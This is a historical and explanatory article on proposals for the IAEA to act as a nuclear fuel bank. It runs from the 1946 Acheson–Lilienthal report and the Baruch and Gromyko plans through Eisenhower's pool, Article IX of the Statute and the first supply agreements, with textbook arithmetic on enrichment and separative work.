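# The IAEA as a nuclear materials bank, from Article IX to the uranium bank in Kazakhstan

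## Enrichment, nuclear fuel and the idea of a bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons. When governments set it up in 1957, they also meant it to work as a bank. States with uranium and plutonium to spare would deposit some with the agency, which would pass it on to states that wanted reactors. Article IX of the agency's Statute still contains the provisions for these deposits. Little of this happened, because states bought from each other directly. The idea has come back several times in smaller forms, most recently as a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan.

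The idea of a nuclear fuel bank keeps coming back because the enrichment plants that help make fuel for most power reactors can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Supporters argue that if states could count on getting fuel from elsewhere, they would have no civilian reason to build such plants.

### From the mine to spent fuel

About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, whose atoms split and release energy in a reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not split. Most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment, and it is hard because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by only 1.27%, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

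A mine ships uranium oxide to a conversion plant, which turns it into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. The enrichment plant feeds this gas into centrifuges. In the European design, rotors 3 to 5 metres tall turn at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade, each passing its output to the next. A fabrication plant then makes the low-enriched uranium (LEU) into fuel for the reactor. The spent fuel contains some plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The operator can store the spent fuel or send it for reprocessing, which separates the plutonium chemically.

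Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment does so if the operator continues to about 90% uranium-235, known as weapons-grade. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, and this plutonium can be used in a bomb without enrichment. Mining, conversion and fabrication do not produce bomb material, and neither does running a reactor, as long as the plutonium stays in the spent fuel.

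### How far reactor fuel is from bomb material

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and puts out two: the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the tails, which are poorer in it. No uranium disappears on the way, so the total mass must balance, and so must the mass of uranium-235. Solving the two balances for the feed gives:

F = P(xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

F and P are the masses of feed and product, and xp, xf and xt are the fractions of uranium-235 in product, feed and tails. The mass of the tails, T, is F − P. A course handout, MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), gives the formula for the effort, or separative work:

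S = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as a stream approaches purity in either isotope. S therefore measures how much more fully the isotopes are separated in the outgoing streams than in the feed. With masses in kilograms, S is in separative work units (SWU), the unit in which companies sell enrichment. S is useful because, according to the MIT handout, it is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and capital required. One European centrifuge delivers 40 to 100 SWU a year.

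Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, requires (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed, of which 217 kg end up as tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

Enriching uranium to 4.5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, takes about 6.2 SWU per kilogram. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade material requires about 23.6 kg of this uranium, provided that the second stage discharges its tails at the natural concentration and the plant reuses them as feed. Producing that 23.6 kg takes 147 of the total 193 SWU, or 76%. If the second stage strips its tails down to 0.3%, the operator needs only 21.4 kg of the 4.5% uranium and the share falls to 69%. Enrichment to reactor grade therefore accounts for roughly three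 quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By the same calculation, enrichment to 20%, the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium (HEU), accounts for about nine tenths.

The imbalance arises because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238. Going from 0.7% to 4.5% uranium-235 removes nearly 200 kg of uranium-238, while going from 4.5% to 90% removes only about another 20 kg.

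A state that enriches uranium for its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the separative work needed for bomb material. The World Nuclear Association estimates that a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year. A plant just big enough to supply it could in principle produce some 725 kg of uranium enriched to 90% a year instead, and one weapon takes a few tens of kilograms. But operators lay out commercial cascades for 5% product, so they would have to rearrange the machines or run the material through again in batches, which inspectors might notice. The state would also still have to build a weapon from the uranium.

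A state that only buys fuel also holds uranium on which three quarters of the enrichment work has been done, but it cannot do the rest without centrifuges. A delivery of LEU would give a large head start to a buyer with a hidden enrichment plant, so whoever runs a fuel bank has to consider carefully who its customers are. Buyers also accumulate plutonium in their spent fuel, and they stay far from bomb material only as long as they cannot reprocess it.

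### The IAEA, its Board and its inspectors

The IAEA helps states use nuclear technology and also polices that use, two jobs that are somewhat in tension. Its help extends beyond electricity to cancer therapy, food preservation and insect control, and annual spending on such assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, according to Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*.

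Member states govern the agency between its annual conferences through a Board of Governors. The Board approves safeguards, supply and storage arrangements and judges whether states have kept their inspection commitments. It found Iran in noncompliance in 2005, two years after the agency confirmed that Iran had pursued undeclared nuclear activities. Any bank that needs the Board's approval to release material therefore depends on the decision of a committee of governments.

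Safeguards are the agency's system of accounting and inspection. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations against what they find. They can report a problem but cannot seize a plant, and they can check only what they have access to. Speaking in New York, Yeaw accused Iran of refusing for nearly a year to give the agency critical access to its highly enriched uranium, or information about it (*Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, pointed to security conditions. Gokmen reported in *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) that agency inspectors were due to visit a newly declared Iranian facility on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its strikes on Iran.

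### Whether states have a right to enrich

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the first paragraph of Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The second paragraph commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued over the omission ever since.

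Iran takes the widest view. At the 2026 conference that reviewed the treaty, Najafi (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, claimed for every party "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle". Russia's position was close to Iran's. Kondratenkov, in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, told delegates that the treaty limits neither how much material a state may produce nor how highly it may enrich it, so long as the state accepts safeguards and diverts nothing to weapons. The underlying legal argument is that sovereign states may do whatever they have not agreed to give up. *Enrichment under the NPT, JCPOA, and UNSR2231*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, explains this argument with reference to the general law of treaties.

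Its target was a 2025 article by Sokolski and Squassoni, who deny that any such right exists. They point out that the treaty never mentions one and that attempts to add a right to the whole fuel cycle failed during the negotiations. They also argue that enrichment and reprocessing are too close to bomb-making for safeguards to work. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, goes further, arguing that fuel-making brought Iran, North Korea and Iraq to or past the point of manufacturing weapons, and that the treaty should "henceforth" bar states without nuclear weapons from it. According to Sokolski, in *Can the NPT keep nuclear weapons from spreading?*, the US delegate told the 2026 conference that there is no "inalienable right" to enrich.

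The word "henceforth" fits a proposal to change the rules better than a reading of the rules that states accepted in 1968. The negotiating history also offers little support for the view that those rules prohibit fuel-making. Britain and Sweden suggested bans on it, and those failed too.

Goodman, who spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, takes a position between the two camps, and the documents support it best. The treaty establishes no explicit right to any particular technology, but it generally permits enrichment for peaceful purposes under safeguards. The Johnson administration said this to the other negotiators and the US Senate. The treaty also doesn't oblige anyone to sell enrichment technology, or even fuel. Several countries proposed amendments that would have created duties to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them.

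The permission is conditional. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, an analysis from the Israeli think tank INSS, stresses that the right lapses if a state does weapons work, so the question in Iran's case is what Iran has been doing. That seems correct, and it turns much of the legal dispute into a factual one, which inspectors are better placed to settle than lawyers. Diplomats have settled neither the legal nor the factual dispute, and the 2026 NPT review conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace the failure largely to the standoff between the United States and Iran. In October Iran's envoy was still defending his country's claim at the UN General Assembly, according to *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran's right to nuclear energy*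 (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

### Four arrangements and one bargain

Goodman reads the treaty as allowing a state to build a plant that takes it most of the way to bomb material, but not guaranteeing fuel to a state that chooses not to build one. Proposals for a nuclear bank try to fill that gap in four different ways.

| Arrangement | What the international body does | What a state gives up |
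|---|---|---|
| International ownership | Owns the fissile material and runs the sensitive plants itself | National plants and title to the material |
| Custody of surplus | Stores material that states own but do not currently need, and releases it for declared civilian use | Free access to part of its own stock |
| Brokerage | Arranges a transfer from a supplier state to a recipient and attaches safeguards; it need not hold any material | Whatever the contract stipulates |
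| Reserve of last resort | Keeps a stock to sell when a state's usual supplier stops for political reasons | Anything from very little to a promise not to enrich, depending on the terms |

People use the word "bank" for all four, which causes confusion because they differ widely in ambition. International ownership would remove the dangerous steps from national control altogether. A reserve of last resort leaves every existing enrichment plant in place and is meant to make the next one unnecessary. Plants that several governments own jointly fall somewhere in between. Eurodif, a French enrichment plant with Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian partners, entitled its foreign owners to a share of the product but gave them no access to the technology.

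In each case, states get access to nuclear material in return for restraint. Suppliers have a decent argument for this bargain, because enrichment is expensive and technically difficult, and a state with a reliable supply of fuel doesn't need to do it. But four companies control almost all of the supply. In 2022 Russia's Rosatom, the European company Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano had 61.4 million of the world's 61.5 million SWU of annual capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association. A customer of any of them depends on the export policy of the government behind it. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that states renouncing enrichment and reprocessing should have reliable access to fuel, some governments suspected an attempt to take away their rights.

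For the bargain to hold, the guarantor must deliver even when delivery is politically inconvenient, since that is the only time the guarantee matters. The recipient must also want a plant mainly because it fears losing its fuel supply. Some governments may have other motives, such as national prestige, an export business or the option of a weapon later, and guaranteed fuel provides none of these.

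## Plans for international ownership of fissile material, 1946 to 1953

The first plan for an international holder of fissile material was the most ambitious. In January 1946 the US government needed a position to take to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to develop one: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power utility; Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb; and three company executives. In March the consultants proposed, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), that an international authority should own the world's uranium and every plant able to turn it into bomb material. The document is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

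### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan at the time, which was for countries to renounce the bomb, keep their own atomic industries and let inspectors in, although they had started from it themselves. Civilian and military programmes share most of their steps, so an inspector in a national plant sees lawful equipment in lawful use and has to judge what the owner intends to do with the product.

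Inspection also posed severe practical difficulties. Inspectors would have to cover every route from ore to weapon and know the technology as well as the operators did. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, the type that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where the country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. They also expected governments to bribe or threaten inspectors, or at least to be accused of it. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

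The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body could mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, a national mine or plant would be illegal whatever its stated purpose. Opening a mine would be what they called a "red light", and inspectors would only need to find the mine, without having to prove intent. The consultants thought this feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that rich deposits occurred only under very special conditions. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process.

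The argument about intentions has aged well. The quarrel over Iran's enrichment programme is largely about what the programme is for.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants called an activity "dangerous" if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, or building the weapon. A new body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on these activities. Nations and companies could carry out other atomic activities under licence.

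| Dangerous: only the Authority | Safe: nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and separating the plutonium | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, with no uranium or thorium added from which to make more |
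| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

"Denatured" fuel was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with something that spoiled it as an explosive. The Authority would make this fuel and lease it out while keeping title to it. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right of entry. They would come mostly as engineers offering advice, and the consultants thought they would learn more that way than through formal inspections. If the Authority suspected a site where it had no right of entry, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government concerned for access. The consultants did not say what would happen if the government refused.

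The Authority would also have produced about half of all atomic power, in its own plants inside the economies of its member states. Making the fuel for safe reactors would release energy, and Barnard and colleagues estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, which the Authority would run. The consultants admitted that they had not worked out how the Authority should dispose of this power or compensate countries for their mines.

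The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged more openly than most plans that a government might send soldiers into a plant on its territory, and that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones within its borders. Everyone would see the seizure, and the other states could take over the plants on their own territory. Where it could, the proposed Atomic Development Authority would also keep its stocks small and denatured, to lengthen the time between a seizure and a bomb.

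The plan offered warning time and, if it broke down, an equal start for every country in the arms race that would follow. This was less security than the phrase "international ownership" suggests. The plan also required the Authority to build the most dangerous kinds of plant in countries that did not have them, because in 1946 all the large ones were in the United States.

### What became of denatured fuel

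Denaturing determined how much of atomic energy nations could have for themselves. Time magazine called it the "heart & soul" of the report. Denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element, which chemistry cannot remove. The natural choice is uranium-238 for uranium-235 and plutonium-240 for plutonium. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons spontaneously, which tends to start the chain reaction too early. Barnard and colleagues wrote that no method then known would make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant. They thought a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

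The report could not give the technical details because they were secret, and newspaper readers took its claim about denaturing to mean more than it did. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, therefore assembled twelve of the project's scientists to clarify the claim. Two of them, Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, had helped write the report. The State Department (1946) published the scientists' statement on 9 April, twelve days after releasing the report. They wrote that a state would probably need one to three years to build plants to remove the denaturant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only months if it already had such plants. In some cases, they added, the denatured material could still explode, though much less effectively. They concluded that denaturing could help a system of controls but could never replace one.

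The idea of denaturing has survived for uranium. Low-enriched uranium is denatured uranium, and centrifuges can reverse the denaturing. This weakness hardly mattered in the 1946 plan, because no state was to have an enrichment plant. Later fuel banks offered the same kind of fuel, but by then states could own centrifuges.

The proposal to denature plutonium held up less well. The US government later disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium. *US 1962 nuclear weapons test of reactor grade Plutonium* (Jones, 2013) explains why the significance of the test is still disputed. The government has not revealed the exact share of plutonium-240, and in 1962 "reactor-grade" covered anything above 7%. Under definitions adopted in the 1970s, plutonium with between 7% and 19% is "fuel-grade". The test therefore does not establish that plutonium from the spent fuel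 of an ordinary power station makes a good bomb. Still, material that its owners called reactor-grade did explode, which weakens the case for relying on plutonium-240 as a safeguard. The search for a better denaturant continued, and Kessler (2007) examined plutonium with 6 to 8% plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off enough heat that it could damage the high explosive around a bomb's core.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's

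President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority, but his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, a looser formula than the consultants' own. The bigger change was his demand for automatic punishment of violations, which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes, went much further than the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

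The UN Security Council decided on sanctions, and any of its five permanent members could veto a decision. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement, but he left the veto unchanged for other matters. He thought a country would not give up a winning weapon for a treaty without penalties. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported warm approval in the hall but considerable private complaint among delegates, who thought the veto clause "unrealistic". Some recent writers have nevertheless taken Baruch's plan as a model for controlling AI.

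The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system and its penalties were in place. The consultants had also sought to protect the American position by having Washington release its knowledge in stages. They assured their readers that if the scheme collapsed at any point, the United States would still be better placed than anyone else to make atomic weapons.

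Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). He wanted the ban first, with control of peaceful uses left to a second agreement. States would outlaw the making and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report in Papers Past, the National Library of New Zealand's newspaper archive. Another report in the archive records Gromyko asking why nations should stockpile atomic weapons if everyone agreed that atomic energy was for the benefit of mankind.

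Gromyko thought the Americans greatly overrated inspection, because only cooperation among states could guarantee peace. In his view, the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, with the veto intact. He also objected to the Americans' manner. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, another report in Papers Past, he said no country had the right to tell the others to accept its plan or go without a convention.

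Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, answered by listing weapons bans that had failed. Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal* reports him saying that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, but that the major states had kept researching both and had built up great stocks of them before and during the war.

Both sides' objections were reasonable. Gromyko asked the United States to destroy its bombs in return for signed promises, when it would have no way to know whether another state was building bombs in secret. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign geologists and hand over its uranium while the United States went on making bombs, and to accept that a council with a Western majority could punish it. No timetable could satisfy both governments, because each wanted the other to take the irreversible step first.

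Gromyko (1946) informed Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* that the UN commission had to report to the Security Council by 31 December 1946. On 30 December the commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a US government chronology that the advocacy group ICAAD posted online. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto any action in the Council.

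In June 1947 the Soviet government responded by proposing that states keep their own plants and an international commission inspect them, which is roughly the system the world later accepted. Bertrand Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the proposal was very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Western majority rejected it because it relied on inspecting national plants, an approach the Acheson–Lilienthal report had ruled out.

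United Nations records show that by the spring of 1948 the Soviet delegate was complaining to the Security Council that almost two years of work had not even produced a convention banning the bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly on which Baruch had based his timetable. According to ICAAD's chronology, the United States, Britain and France offered the majority plan again in November 1951, "unless a better or not less effective system could be devised", and the Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks.

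The plan would probably have failed even without the fight over the veto. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

### Eisenhower's pool

President Eisenhower's plan was much smaller. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments chiefly involved hand over some uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and protect it in a "bank of fissionable material", which scientists would make "essentially immune to surprise seizure". The agency's more important job would be to allocate the material to agriculture,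 medicine and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He thought the plan's great virtue was that governments could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection.

The speech also presented the pool as a way to start reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles. Any material deposited in the bank would no longer be available for bombs. If both sides contributed equal amounts, they would disarm gradually, and nobody would have to inspect their arsenals because the agency could weigh what arrived.

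Matched contributions favour whoever has more to begin with. Suppose that the United States holds A kilograms and the Soviet Union B, and that the Americans deposit k kilograms for each Soviet kilogram. After the Soviet Union has deposited x, the ratio of the remaining stockpiles is

(A − kx) / (B − x)

and this is greater than A/B whenever k is less than A/B. Take invented stockpiles of 1,000 kg and 200 kg, a ratio of five to one. If each side deposits 100 kg, 900 kg face 100 kg and the ratio becomes nine to one. If the Americans generously put in three times as much as the Soviets, 700 kg face 100 kg, and their lead has still grown to seven to one.

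In September 1953 Eisenhower's national security adviser, Robert Cutler, passed on to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the idea of a contribution that the United States could spare and the Soviet Union would find hard to match. Strauss (1953) replied to the president's questions a week later in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

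However, the arithmetic leaves out new production. Both countries were still making fissile material, and a stockpile shrinks only if its owner deposits more each year than it makes. If the United States makes 300 kg in a year and deposits 100 kg, its stockpile grows by 200 kg.

According to ICAAD's chronology, the Soviet government agreed to talk in its reply of December 1953 but wanted to discuss an unconditional pledge not to use atomic weapons. It also objected that states would put only a small part of their material into the pool and go on making bombs with the rest. In an April 1954 note, it added that reactors can turn harmless material into bomb material while they generate electricity, so spreading peaceful atomic energy could increase the amount available for weapons. The objection was technically correct, although the Soviet Union plainly had an interest in refusing an exchange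 that would leave it further behind.

American officials had made both points among themselves. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, dated 28 December 1953, Robert Bowie (1953), who headed the State Department's planning office, wrote that a complete control plan would have to cover the production, storage and use of fissile material. The pool, by contrast, "need not affect in any way the production of atomic materials" and might take in only a very small part of what states made and held. Bowie also worried that if nuclear power stations became common, substantial amounts of fissile material would be scattered around the world. He listed some limits on this danger: reactors were expensive, good design could make the fuel hard to remove and convert, and a country that depended on a reactor for electricity would hesitate to shut it down to make a bomb.

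C. D. Jackson, the presidential adviser who had worked on the speech, saw the pool partly as a topic for private arms talks with Moscow. In *The President's Atomic Proposal Before the UN*, he wrote that the Soviet reply had "put the ball in our court" and wanted the United States to respond as soon as possible. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter reported in January 1954 that few informed observers expected the pool to break the deadlock, but that there was at least some movement.

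### From ownership to voluntary deposit

Under the 1946 plan, opening a uranium mine would itself have broken the rules, giving a clear warning, or "red light". Eisenhower's plan removed that warning by letting governments keep their mines, enrichment plants and bombs, and decide how much material to hand over. Supervisors of pool material in a recipient country would again have to work out what the user intended, which the 1946 consultants had thought inspectors could not do on their own.

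The pool could start with a few kilograms of fissile material and without an agreement about weapons. Bowie noticed that this also made storage easier, because governments that kept far larger stocks at home would worry less about someone seizing the agency's material. The bank was acceptable because governments would depend on it for so little. When diplomats wrote the pool into Article IX of the IAEA Statute, they let each member deposit as much as it saw fit.

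## Article IX of the IAEA Statute and why states did not use it

Governments signed the IAEA's Statute in New York in October 1956, after two and a half years of negotiation. Article IX sets the rules for depositing nuclear material with the agency, and Article XI sets the rules for obtaining it. A few other articles cover payment and the conditions the agency may impose.

### Putting material in and getting it out

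Under Article IX of the IAEA Statute, a member and the agency agree on the terms of each deposit. The Board of Governors can limit how much natural uranium and thorium the agency accepts, since members might otherwise use the agency to get rid of surpluses. The Board has no such power over enriched uranium and plutonium. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, quote the South African delegate as explaining that a right to refuse these materials would conflict with the pool's disarmament purpose.

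The donor can choose to keep the material itself or, if the agency agrees, store it in an agency depot. The agency must protect its own depots against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and must not let large amounts build up in any one country or region. The consultants of 1946 had wanted to spread stockpiles for the same reason. Bechhoefer and Stein thought Vienna, the agency's future headquarters, a poor place for a depot. They suggested an island, where staff could dump the material into the sea in an emergency.

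A member that has made material available must deliver it "without delay" to whichever member the agency names. The agency can demand material for itself only if that material is "really necessary" for its own facilities and research. Soviet negotiators insisted on the word "really". The restriction prevents the agency from building up a reserve by calling in the material members have made available. Most material would therefore go straight from donor to user, and the agency would hold only what a donor asked it to store.

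A donor has no right to choose who uses its material. The Board decides how to use the material, and a donor cannot require the agency to keep its deposit separate or reserve it for a particular project. The donor also needs the Board's approval to change the quantity. In *Roles of the Agency* (2006), a paper he gave as the agency's legal adviser, Rautenbach concluded that a donor accepts equal access for all members and cannot easily back out because of a quarrel with one of them.

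Article III bars the agency from attaching political, economic or military conditions to its help only if they are "incompatible with the provisions of this Statute", so it does not rule out politics entirely. The Statute itself requires safeguards as a condition, and the Board may also consider such "other matters as may be relevant" when it reviews a request. It decides by simple majority, so a state with enough opponents on the Board could be refused.

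To obtain material, a state has to propose a project and explain its purpose. The agency may send experts to examine it. The Board then considers whether the project is technically sound, whether the state has the money and trained staff, whether its safety plans are adequate, what poorer regions need, and whether the state could get the material elsewhere. A state that could buy from the United States therefore had a weaker case for help. If the Board approves the project, the state signs an agreement not to use the assistance for any military purpose and to accept safeguards.

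Under Article XIII the agency pays the donor, unless the two agree otherwise. Under Article XIV it recovers the cost from the recipient, along with a uniform charge for storage and handling. Voluntary contributions can reduce the bill. Bechhoefer and Stein worried that part of the cost of safeguards would also be added to the price, making the agency's fuel more expensive than a supplier government's. They suggested that donors could sell to the agency below cost. According to *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (Willrich 1966), the problem did not arise in the early years because the agency bore the whole cost of its safeguards.

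The short commitment was a more serious weakness. Unless the Board decides otherwise, a member's offer covers only the next calendar year. Donors understandably wanted to see how the agency performed before they promised more, but nobody would build a power reactor with only one year's fuel assured.

### From bank to broker

Diplomats argued from the day of Eisenhower's speech over whether the agency should be a "bank", which would hold fissile material, or a "clearing house", which would only arrange transfers between countries. The United States gave the Soviet ambassador a first outline of the Statute in March 1954. Eight Western and allied governments produced a full draft in August 1955. Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union then joined them, and the twelve revised the draft the following spring.

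The United States made the most important concession early. In November 1954 Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet delegate, complained to a UN committee that the term "clearing house" was unclear. He argued that if governments needed the agency's approval to send material to each other, the agency could reject a country's plans for peaceful nuclear energy. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, replied that the agency would control only the material set aside for its own projects, and that any state could supply any other without its approval.

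Lodge's answer addressed the objection about sovereignty, but it meant giving up the monopoly that had been central to the 1946 plan. The agency would have to compete with its own members, and those with the most material to deposit would be its strongest competitors.

The negotiators also removed an incentive to deposit material. The August 1955 draft reserved some seats on the Board for countries that contributed material or technical help. The 1956 draft dropped this requirement, and the five most advanced nuclear countries could keep their seats whether they contributed or not. Denmark and Iran proposed an amendment to have the Board take contributions into account again, but withdrew it after the South African delegate objected that contributions would be hard to value or even define.

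The bank nevertheless stayed in the text. The Soviet government accepted in October 1955 that the agency could hold material as well as arrange transfers, and the final Statute requires the agency to acquire storage facilities "as soon as practicable". Bechhoefer and Stein thought the Statute clearly authorised a bank, and they expected the agency to become one. But a member that wanted to supply reactor fuel abroad did not have to use the agency and had little to gain from doing so.

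### The first offers

Britain promised the future agency 20 kg of fissile material in November 1954, and the Soviet Union promised 50 kg in July 1955. On the last day of the 1956 conference, Strauss, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, read out Eisenhower's offer of 5,000 kg of uranium-235. The United States would also match whatever all the other members contributed before July 1960. Eisenhower took the 5,000 kg from 20,000 kg that he had set aside that February for peaceful use by "friendly nations", which left 15,000 kg for countries that dealt with Washington directly.

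The agency and the three governments did not sign agreements on these offers until 11 May 1959. The main terms, from the IAEA's *Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials to the Agency* (1959), were as follows.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 5,000 kg, plus the matching amount | 50 kg | 20 kg |
| Price | The Atomic Energy Commission's published domestic charges; it could give away up to $50,000 worth a year for research or medical therapy | Based on the lowest international prices at the time of delivery | No worse than the best terms offered to any other foreign customer |
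| Enrichment | Up to 20%, or higher by agreement for research and test reactors | Up to 20% | Up to 20%, or higher by agreement for research and test reactors |
| Storage before delivery | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
| Duration | 20 years | Until one year after either side gives notice | Until the end of any year after 1960 in which Britain gives notice |

Sterling Cole, the agency's director general, said the agency could now draw on more than 5,100 kg. This figure presumably includes the American match for the Soviet and British offers, which brings the total to 5,140 kg. The United States accounted for nearly 99% of that total.

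A modern 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 22.6 tonnes of 4.5% enriched uranium a year, containing about 1,000 kg of uranium-235. The American offer would have run one such reactor for about five years, the Soviet offer for 18 days and the British offer for a week. Reactors in the 1950s were much smaller, so the American contribution was substantial at the time, but the Soviet and British contributions were still only token amounts.

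The offers did little for disarmament. Strauss told the conference he hoped the agency would divert important amounts of material from bomb arsenals. But the matching promise, which could have drawn large quantities from both superpowers, added only 70 kg, going by the 1959 figures. Bechhoefer and Stein had already predicted that the Statute would do little, if anything, to reduce the existing nuclear powers' capacity to make weapons.

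All three donors kept their uranium at home, so the agency had no stocks to store in a depot and the rule against concentrating them in one region did not come into play. Each delivery also required further agreement on price, form and timing, usually in a separate contract. A donor that objected to a recipient could therefore drag out the negotiations, despite its duty to deliver "without delay".

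The agreements created no new supply. *Supply of Nuclear Materials*, a 1959 article in the IAEA's bulletin, acknowledged that members had already made these offers by 1957. The agreements did give the agency standing terms, so it would not have to start from nothing with each request. They also lasted, and the IAEA lists amendments to the American one from 1974 and 1980.

### Japan's three tonnes

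Japan made the first request before these agreements existed, asking for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. Several members had offered natural uranium or thorium at the agency's first General Conference in 1957, but the agency invited tenders anyway. Canada supplied the uranium free of charge. The IAEA's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* gives 24 March 1959 as the date of the three legal instruments, which cover about 3,000 kg of uranium metal.

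Japan received its uranium, and with the transfer the IAEA used its safeguards for the first time. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, describes uranium imported from Canada as the first material placed under safeguards, though it dates the import to 1958.

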